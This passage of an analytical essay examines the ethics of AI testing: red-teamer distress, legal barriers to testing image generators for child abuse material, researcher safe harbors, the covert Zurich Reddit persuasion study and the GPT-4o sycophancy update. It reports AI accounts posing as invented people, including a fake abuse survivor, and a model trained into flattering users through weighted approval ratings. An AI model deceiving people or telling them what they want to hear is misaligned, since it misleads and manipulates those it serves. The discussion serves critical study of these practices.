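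The numbers don't show how many participants were both hurt and enthusiastic. Fourteen and five add up to 19, so those who wanted more time and those who needed support could be almost entirely different people.

Part of the conflict came from how the researchers defined success, since participants succeeded by drawing out an insult and were often reassured when they failed. One woman said she felt more relieved when the chatbot resisted than when her attack succeeded. Kim and colleagues therefore propose that red teams also count good answers as successes. Developers could use those answers too. Participants found the chatbots' defenses of regional graduates repetitive, and one called repeating the same safe answer hypocritical.

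### What a study of lasting harm would need

The experiment tracked how participants felt only until right after the task. They completed the second set of questionnaires before the break and debriefing, so the results can't show whether those safeguards helped. The researchers did not measure sustained distress, though no participant reported any to them.

Research on trauma gives some reason to expect that most people would recover. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined results from 73,959 people who had answered researchers' questions about traumatic experiences. Some felt immediate distress, especially those with a history of trauma or PTSD, but the distress was not extreme and participants generally did not regret taking part. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites another meta-analysis,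 in which about 25 percent of adults reported distressing effects from such research. This is the same proportion as Kim and colleagues' five in 20, but the two figures cover different reactions.

The comparison has an important weakness. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study: For most, taking part in trauma research not harmful* (2015), Jaffe points out that talking about a trauma is different from living through one. The Korean participants recalled old insults and also received new ones, some closely resembling what people had said to them before.

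Researchers would need comparison groups to learn whether such insults do lasting harm. Some graduates of regional universities could attack a chatbot on an unrelated subject, which would show how much of the distress comes from red teaming itself. Graduates of universities in Seoul could make the same attacks about *jibangdae*, which would show how much of it depends on belonging to the stereotyped group. Other regional graduates could read the insults without asking for them, which would test Pendse and colleagues' idea that playing the attacker adds to the harm.

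The study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between any two groups. The researchers would have to measure everyone, including those who dropped out, before the work began and again weeks and months later. They would also need clinical interviews, because questionnaires alone can overstate PTSD, as in *I've Seen Enough*.

One session is also a poor guide to the effects of doing this work every week. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a study that randomly assigned people to months of insults. Researchers could more easily justify tracking newly hired red teamers, starting before their first day, though people who choose the job may differ from those who avoid it. Because Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants with trauma symptoms, their results may understate the distress at a company that does not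 screen applicants.

### Weighing empowerment against distress

Researchers disagree about which benefits an ethics board should weigh against a study's risks. *The role of inclusion benefits in ethics committee assessment of research studies* argues that boards should consider the gains participants describe, such as knowledge or solidarity with their community, unless participants are clearly mistaken. Bierer, Gelinas and Silverman (2025) take a stricter view in *Benefits that Offset Research Risks and Burdens are Qualitatively Different*, arguing that indirect benefits, such as payments, differ fundamentally from the direct benefits that justify risk. One reason to be strict is that researchers could otherwise offset an avoidable danger by adding something pleasant.

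Empowerment is hard to place in this scheme. It came from the attacks themselves, so researchers can't hand out more of it as they could with a payment, but they can encourage it. The training session presented red teaming as a way to make AI safer, and Kim and colleagues recommend telling future recruits about the work's positive side. A company could use the same message to persuade people to put up with insults for ordinary pay.

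The evidence of empowerment is also weaker than the evidence of distress. No questionnaire measured participants' sense of agency, and positive mood did not rise. Their accounts of agency came from interviews with the research team. Those accounts may still be true, and distress doesn't rule them out. *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, a study of bereavement research, found that people could be distressed by an interview and still find it helpful.

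Whether participants were mistaken depends partly on what happens to their work. Some hoped to make AI fairer. Their attacks may be useful, because the South Korean government funded the experiment as part of a project to develop safety tests and data for generative AI. But the companies behind the chatbots took no part in it. Participants also learned how easily anyone can steer a chatbot into prejudice, which benefits them even if no developer reads the results.

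Participants are the best judges of what the experience was worth to them, but they can't easily judge whether the researchers could have made it safer. An independent board should decide that before anyone weighs the benefits. Pride may be a good reason to accept unavoidable distress, but it doesn't justify leaving out a break, and one participant's pride can't make up for another's shame. Most participants said soon after the task that they would do it again. Their answers a month later would be better evidence, especially from the five who had needed support.

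## Testers whose work produces illegal or dangerous material

A tester who gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a child may have committed a serious crime, even if an employer assigned the test and the tester deletes the picture immediately. By contrast, the participants in the Korean experiment broke no law by getting a chatbot to insult them.

In England and Wales, it is a crime to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (a computer-made image that looks like a photograph) of a child. Possessing either is a separate crime, and neither offense requires a bad motive. The *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc* protects a defendant who proves that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the intelligence services have their own exceptions. A red teamer could argue that finding a model's faults prevents crime,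 but would have to prove this in court, and might struggle to show that the image was necessary when the company could have skipped the test.

Most companies would rather not risk a court case. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote in November 2025, says that the law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce such images, or at least exposes them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers can't tell when a safeguard has failed or whether a repair has worked. The Technology Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying within the law. Those two aims conflict because a real offender keeps going until the model produces the image, and a tester who does the same may break the law.

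A tester can stay within the law by checking that a filter rejects forbidden requests, without letting the model generate any images. This shows which requests the filter blocks, but not what the model would produce if one got through.

Lawful testing is even harder because it takes many attempts to show that failures are rare. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. It would need about 30,000 attempts (three divided by the target rate), all of them blocked. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the same test would produce about 30 illegal images. Stopping at the first success would reduce that to one, but the developer would still have an illegal image and would not know how often the safeguards fail.

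### Britain's authorized testers

On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed to let chosen organizations run these tests without committing a crime. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Reports to the IWF of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The IWF (2026) then found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

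An earlier draft of the Crime and Policing Bill allowed ministers to authorize tests of image generators built for child abuse. The November amendments extended this to ordinary AI models and to other illegal content. That content includes extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to a letter to the opposition from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (*Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). The final list of offenses also includes possessing a manual on how to abuse children, so the defense could protect people who test chatbots' text as well as their images.

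Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Home Secretary authorize people to test a technology, attach conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorization. Ministers may charge fees to cover their costs and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Act does not specify the conditions. The UK Government argued that they would be technical and would have to change as AI does. Both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations under this section, but they do not vote on who becomes a tester. In January 2026 a committee of the Scottish Parliament (2026) sent questions about this power to the Scottish and UK governments.

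Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only allows ministers to create the defense through regulations, and a tester would then also need an authorization. Until both are in place, someone who produces an illegal image during a test is in the same legal position as before. The Act's new offense of making or possessing an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison, was also not in force by August 2026.

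The regulations will also have to define who counts as authorized. If ministers authorize a company, its salaried engineers will presumably be covered, but red teamers it hires through an outsourcing firm might not be. A British defense would not protect a contractor in Nairobi if Kenyan police found the files.

No developer has to apply. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, and three other peers proposed an amendment that would have required online services to assess the risk that their systems could produce abuse images. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers show that providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Crime and Policing Act's clauses on image generators contain no such duty. Ministers can extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, and they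 must report to Parliament on their progress by December 31, 2026. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported at the time of the announcement that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

### The American gap

Federal law in the United States also bans child sexual abuse images, with no general exception for safety testing. A 2002 Supreme Court decision makes the law harder to apply to AI, because it held that Congress could not ban computer-generated images merely because they appear to show a child. Obscene images and images that use an identifiable child's likeness are still illegal. A tester can't know in advance whether a model will produce a legal or an illegal image, and may not be able to tell afterwards.

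In a New York Times essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that current laws don't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing. She wants Congress to create a safe harbor, a rule that shields people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. She told Tech Policy Press in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the law should encourage the big companies to make their models as safe as possible because tens of millions of people use them every day.

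The essay appeared in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent and some countries had banned it. According to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page, she called for immediate hearings to work out what a safe harbor should cover. Britain was further along than the United States, because its ministers had already drafted the clauses.

A safe harbor could let offenders caught with abuse images claim they were testing a model. Britain avoids this by naming testers in advance, but a university group that suspects a fault in a model has to wait for a minister's approval. Congress could instead protect only companies testing their own models under written protocols. That would cover most of the people paid to do the work, but not the outsiders who often find faults a company missed.

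### The people in the training data

Children whose abuse was photographed also have a stake in these tests. Tech Policy Press reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, and that these models' training data contained pictures of real abuse. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, documented such material in a major training dataset in a report cited in the notes to Stanford Law School's podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

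The people in those pictures are unusual research bystanders. A test may draw on what the model learned from images of their abuse, and nobody has asked for their consent. In practice they can't give it, since most will never learn that their pictures were in the data, and telling them could be cruel.

The people pictured in abuse images have conflicting interests. Some would presumably object to anyone making more such images for any reason, but they also have an interest in preventing offenders from making them, which testing serves. Testing can't remove their pictures from the training data. A developer can search the data for known abuse images and delete them, which ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls than testing the finished model. Testing is still necessary after deletion because a model can combine things it learned separately. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child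 Sex Abuse Imagery* describes how models trained on sexually explicit imagery can generate realistic new explicit content on ordinary consumer hardware.

Testing helps most before release and when the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can then fix a fault for every user at once. It helps least when an open-source model is already on thousands of private computers, because those copies can't be recalled, though testing may still help the police build a case. Testers bear much the same risk in both situations. A person may have to look at a newly generated image because it won't be on the lists that platforms use to block known abuse images.

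On balance, authorized testing seems justified for models that millions of people will use, because otherwise offenders will find the faults first and make far more images than a careful tester would. But this justifies making only as many images as the test needs. A developer should clean the training data first, use software to sort the results, cap the number of images that people view and delete the rest.

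Under the British plan, a group of experts will advise on protecting the data and preventing leaks, and will support researchers whom the testing could affect emotionally, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). The Act does not mention testers' well-being, but ministers could make psychological support a condition of authorization. A company that failed to provide it could then lose its permission to test and might be fined.

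### Breaking the terms of use

Outside researchers face a legal risk even when everything they produce is lawful. Every major AI company has a usage policy, which typically forbids trying to get hateful, deceptive or dangerous answers, including many that are legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking this policy also breaks the company's terms of service. A researcher could therefore lose their account or be sued for doing, without permission, the same work that Anthropic paid its crowdworkers to do.

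Some of the 23 people who wrote the paper said they had experienced the effects of these restrictions firsthand. The paper proposes two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend these researchers' accounts for testing. The second promise matters because a suspension costs the company nothing and can end a project overnight, whereas lawsuits are slow and rare.

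Companies can reasonably reply that a fraudster's requests look much like a researcher's. To address this, the paper proposes letting a university or another independent body vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended users a proper appeal. Many companies run access programs for researchers they select, but the paper describes these as a poor substitute because they represent few communities, lack funding and are not independent of the company's interests.

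OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper, Longpre and colleagues wrote in a blog post. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta protected traditional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. A researcher who followed every rule could therefore still depend on the judgment of the company whose flaws they had exposed.

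Progress since then has been limited. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) repeated the finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, and said that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

Copyright law posed another threat because it forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and a chatbot's safeguards might count as a lock. The US Copyright Office clarified that common red-teaming techniques do not break this rule, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The clarification covers only one section of one law.

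| Protection | What it would prevent | Who would qualify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defense | Prosecution for the listed offenses | Testers authorized by the Home Secretary | Power in force since June 2026, but the defense needs regulations |
| US safe harbor | Federal prosecution | For Congress to decide | Proposal |
| Company's legal safe harbor | A lawsuit by that company | Researchers acting in good faith | Partial at some companies |
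| Company's technical safe harbor | Suspension of the researcher's account | Researchers vetted in advance or successful on appeal | Proposal |

A company can waive only its own claims, so even the broadest safe harbor from OpenAI would not stop a prosecutor from charging a researcher who used its model to produce an abuse image.

### Keeping dangerous answers secret

In biological testing, an answer that would help someone spread a disease may be legal to possess but could put many people at risk if it leaked. Ahmad and colleagues, in their account of OpenAI's red teaming, warn that test results can help attackers, and they call for strict control over access to those results.

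Such control usually means that only people who need a result can open it, on machines that record who opens it. A laboratory can keep the most dangerous material encrypted on computers with no internet connection, and give everyone else a score instead of the model's answer. It also needs a date for deleting the files, since each extra copy or year of storage adds to the chance of a leak. Early deletion matters even more for abuse images, because possessing them is itself a crime.

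Secrecy adds to the burden on testers as a group, because each company has to put its own testers through similar work. Anthropic published its crowdworkers' attacks for other developers to reuse, but nobody can safely publish the worst biological answers.

Some of this testing relies on volunteers. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with little training do something dangerous. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either a chatbot and the internet or the internet alone. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Researchers can replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, which is safer for everyone but leaves more doubt about what the result means.

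Volunteers may have to pass a background check, work on supervised computers, hand in their notes and keep what they learned confidential. Using a supervised computer also protects volunteers, whose search history could otherwise alarm the police. Researchers can't describe the most sensitive material to volunteers who have not yet agreed to secrecy, which makes informed consent difficult. They can still disclose the general subject, the length of the confidentiality agreement and what happens to volunteers' records. Volunteers can leave a trial early, but they must still keep the material confidential because they retain what they have learned.

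### What testers can't talk about

Access restrictions that protect the public can also isolate testers. Colleagues are often the easiest people to talk to, but the person at the next desk may not be allowed to know what the tester saw. On a small project, only two or three people may be allowed to know.

Like the Facebook moderators in Nairobi, testers may think that a non-disclosure agreement stops them from confiding in a therapist. A tester who has produced abuse images also has to worry about admitting to a possible crime, and one who tests a model on biological weapons may fear that any detail would reveal too much. A therapist usually needs to know what kind of material the tester saw and how it affected them, but not the prompt that produced it or the technical content of the answer. An employer could write that distinction into the contract and pay for a clinician who has agreed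 to the same confidentiality rules. The clinician should not report to the employer.

Going to the press is the most difficult option. A tester who believes that a company has ignored a dangerous result could give a reporter the dates, the warnings and the names of the managers who received them. But the reporter would want to see the result before publishing, and a tester who handed it over would cause the leak that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

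## AI experiments on Reddit users and on people seeking therapy

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike red teamers and labelers, who at least know they are working on an AI system, the forum's users did not know they were in a study. Posters award a "delta" to anyone whose reply they find convincing, and the researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive the AI was.

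### How the accounts argued

The team described its method in a short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. For the personalized version, a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The researchers had trained the "community aligned" version on past comments that had earned deltas. In every case the software drafted 16 replies, used a model to pick the best in a knockout tournament and posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

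Some replies used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one in which the supposed writer described being sexually abused at 15. Another account criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The team said that a researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so a researcher presumably read and approved the abuse story.

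Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found a first-person claim to some identity in 657 of them (42.9 percent). This suggests that false identities were a routine part of the method. However, 657 is not a count of comments that faked a trauma, because the definition of identity includes ordinary jobs and nationalities, and a language model classified the comments.

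The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 posted 10 to 15 comments a day. This is apparently their combined rate, since it would produce 1,200 to 1,800 comments over four months. The whole forum gets about 7,000 comments a day.

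| Version | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post, plus training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

These rates come from only 478 posts, because more than half of the 1,061 that the team answered were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments received about 70 deltas in all. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's success rate would drop to 6.6 percent. That is still more than twice the human rate, although a fair comparison would have to treat the human comments the same way.

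The personalized version, which used profiles of the posters, beat the generic one by 1.2 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. So the team has no good evidence that the guesses about posters' ethnicity and politics, which it collected without their permission, made the AI more persuasive.

A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion, because it shows that someone found an argument good that day but not whether they still held the new view a month later. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the study for failing to control for bots and trolls among the posters or for how the forum's reward system works.

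### The committee's advice and Reddit's response

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The committee's recommendations are not legally binding, and the researchers ran the study without telling participants, breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The team still wrote in its summary that the committee had approved the study. According to Pursuit, nobody sought approval for the switch to personalized replies.

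It is also unclear who was responsible for the experiment. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The university therefore says the researchers are responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, said she would first have to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

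The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the forum about it on April 26. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They had worked with other researchers and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined because the forum felt like "a safe human place", told The Washington Post that he felt violated. He also thought the researchers meant well and were right about the danger.

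Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit also improved its tools for detecting such activity.

The moderators asked the university to block publication, arguing that it would encourage similar experiments. The university replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks "minimal". It gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. Retraction Watch saved a copy of their summary that anyone can still read, but other scientists have no full paper to use to check the analysis.

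### Would asking have spoiled the test?

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, so an experiment that asks for consent can't show how well people resist covert propaganda. They also said they had chosen an ethical setting, since users of this forum ask for arguments against their own views. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the note to the moderators in which they made this second point.

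Research ethics allows some deception. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that before approving a study without consent, she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Researchers must also debrief participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

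American rules are similar. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which a US ethics board may waive consent, including that the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. The American Psychological Association's standards, reprinted in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, forbid deception in research likely to cause severe emotional distress. These rules are a reasonable standard for judging the Swiss team's defense, though they did not bind the team.

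The university's description of the risk as "minimal" was a judgment, because nobody measured participants' distress. In the team's favor, its comments were a tiny share of the forum's traffic, and people on Reddit already argue with strangers who may be lying. Most of the replies probably did no harm. But Hurst thinks the trauma therapist persona alone would have disqualified the study as low-risk. The fake abuse survivor answered a post about sexual violence against men, which real survivors were likely to read.

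The team could have avoided much of this risk by instructing the AI never to claim a personal history. The experiment would still have tested whether covert AI arguments persuade people, though it would have revealed less about what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. But the summary does not report separate results for comments with and without invented identities, so readers cannot tell how much the false stories affected persuasion.

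The forum also bore a risk that rules about individual participants tend not to cover. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Hurst says that researchers who study a community need permission from whoever protects it, much as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils. On that view, the moderators' likely refusal was a reason for the researchers to go elsewhere.

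Other researchers have tested covert persuasion on people who agreed to be in a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then held a typed conversation without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave the AI a secret incentive to steer participants and told them about it at the end. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* told some participants that a chatbot was human, but recruited only people who had already said they were willing to join deceptive studies.

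Researchers can obtain consent even for studies in which an AI promotes falsehoods. Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI and that its information might be wrong. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

These experiments answer most of the question, but they can't show how people react in their own community, to a topic they chose, when they aren't thinking about a study. The Zurich team was right that this may matter. Researchers could get closer to those conditions by asking forum members months ahead to agree to an unannounced test. Another option is partial disclosure. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) used Reddit accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots,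 but concedes that some users may not have noticed. Both methods would lose some realism, and volunteers may be more or less trusting than people who don't volunteer.

The psychologists' standards require researchers to debrief participants by the end of data collection at the latest. Forum members got their explanation 40 days after the team wrote to the moderators, in a public announcement that anyone who had since left Reddit would probably never see.

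The defense therefore doesn't justify everything the team did. A covert test might be defensible if it used no false biographies or profiling, had the moderators' permission and ended with a message to each participant. Some researchers would reject even that. According to *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, the decision laboratory at ETH Zurich forbids lying to participants under any circumstances. The laboratory wants future volunteers to believe what researchers tell them. The same concern applies to Reddit, where one team's deception can make people suspicious of later researchers.

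### Facebook's week of altered feeds

The best-known precedent is Facebook's January 2012 experiment on 689,003 users. For one week, software showed one group fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words in their news feeds, and another group fewer that contained negative words. Facebook's Adam Kramer and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Those who saw fewer negative posts shifted slightly the other way. Kramer and his co-authors called this emotional contagion.

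Kramer and his co-authors wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that clicking through a policy is not informed consent, and Forbes found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one co-author worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal then published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal research rules.

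Some ethicists defended the experiment. Michelle Meyer and several colleagues argued in *Nature* that Facebook already used software to select which posts people saw, and that nobody knew how this affected their moods. They reasoned that if a company may change everyone's feed without checking the effects, it makes little sense to condemn it for trying the change on a few people and measuring the result. They also feared that the outrage would lead companies to keep such findings secret.

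That is a good argument for running tests, but a weaker one for running them without asking users. Detecting an effect this small takes about 40,000 people per group, so a handful of volunteers would have been too few. But Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and could have invited them to join occasional unannounced experiments. If one person in 10,000 had reacted badly, about 69 people would have been affected, and Facebook had no procedure for finding them. Swissinfo reports that the company first defended the study as important and later admitted it had conducted it the wrong way.

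Some of the arguments used to defend Facebook's experiment don't apply to the Zurich team's. Facebook hid genuine posts on its own service and told nobody anything false. The Zurich team posted as invented people on a forum whose rules forbade it, and its comments would not otherwise have appeared there. However, Facebook aimed to change the moods of people who hadn't asked for that, while the posters on r/changemyview had at least asked for an argument.

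### Koko's borrowed words

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that Koko had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. Koko's users describe a problem anonymously, and other users reply with encouragement. During the test, these helpers could ask GPT-3 to draft a reply, then send it, edit it or write their own. Morris said that the AI had helped with about 30,000 messages, that recipients rated these more highly than messages people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half.

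Morris added that Koko had quickly withdrawn the feature because once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly experimented on people in distress. Morris replied that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 without knowing it. The helpers chose whether to use it, and Koko labeled the replies as written in collaboration with its bot. He also argued that the test was exempt from informed consent requirements.

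The label is a better defense against the charge of deception than against the charge of missing consent. Someone who has just described a crisis and gets a reply with a note about a bot learns how the reply was written, but has not agreed to help evaluate the method and has little chance to think it over at that moment. The helpers had a much better chance, since they saw the draft before deciding whether to use it.

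The ratings are weak evidence of whether the AI helped anyone. Helpers decided when to use it, so they may have used it more for simple problems. People could also rate a message highly because they liked it, even if their depression didn't ease.

Later research explains why people might dislike such help even when the words are good. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for mental health forums, participants worried that people seeking support would no longer know whether anyone had read their posts. The paper uses the term "authorship spillover" for a wider version of this problem, in which people doubt replies that humans wrote unaided simply because the tool is available. Gilbert had the same fear for r/changemyview. In both settings, even people who never received an AI message could lose trust in the replies they got.

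### Dartmouth's supervised trial

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained to give therapy. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported the first randomized trial of it in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people who were actively suicidal. All the participants consented and knew that Therabot was a machine. The researchers gave 106 randomly chosen participants access for four weeks, with optional use for four more, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

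| Symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 |

Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.9 points among Therabot's users and by 4.2 points among people on a waiting list. Without the waiting-list group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with about twice as much improvement as the comparison supports. Koko had no such group. But the Therabot trial still can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the benefit of getting any attention at all, and people who know they are waiting for treatment may improve less than they otherwise would.

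Participants knew from the start that Therabot was a machine, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. This suggests that people at Koko were troubled by learning that words they had taken for a person's came from a machine, though the two services are too different for a firm conclusion.

Koko's test showed how ordinary users behaved in real conversations, which Dartmouth's could not. Many of Koko's helpers chose to let a machine write for them. Recruiting, screening and closely monitoring people changes the conditions a trial is meant to study. Therabot's results apply to volunteers who were not suicidal and were monitored by staff. They can't show what happens when a person in crisis uses a similar chatbot with nobody monitoring the conversation.

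Dartmouth's staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times, for instance after it gave medical advice. Together, that is about one intervention for every four users. Koko's announcement included no comparable count of harms.

A rough calculation gives the staff time such supervision would require. Therabot's users spent an average of more than six hours each with it, or at least 636 hours in total. If a reviewer can read a typed conversation in a third of the time it took to write, checking everything would take about 212 hours, or 26 hours a week over eight weeks, which one part-time employee could do. At the same level of use, 4,000 people, the number Koko reached, would require 1,000 hours of review a week, or 25 full-time reviewers, and a chatbot with a million users would need more than 6,000 reviewers.

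A company could cut that number by having software flag worrying conversations and sending only those to staff. As with automated red teaming, reviewers would then see mostly the worst material, in this case conversations about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

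## The GPT-4o release and the users who met its faults first

OpenAI develops ChatGPT through iterative deployment, which means releasing an AI system in stages and using what the developer learns from real users to improve the next version. Users receive each new version of ChatGPT as an ordinary product update, so the first people to encounter a fault often don't know they are testing it. Participants in Dartmouth's Therabot trial, by contrast, had agreed to test a chatbot, and staff monitored their safety.

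*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of an update that went wrong, explains why the company's tests can miss problems. OpenAI tests extensively for dangers it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons. But it can't predict every problem, and it finds that real use exposes subtle ones, such as a change in tone. People also change how they use a product. OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and tests written before such a change can miss the risks it brings.

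### How approval became a training signal

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and engineers decide how much weight each gets.

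The April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked good by itself, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and here it included endorsing their doubts, anger and rash plans.

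Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make training favor flattering answers over frank ones. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.55. If the main signal's share falls to 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62, even though the scores from each source are the same.

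### From launch to rollback

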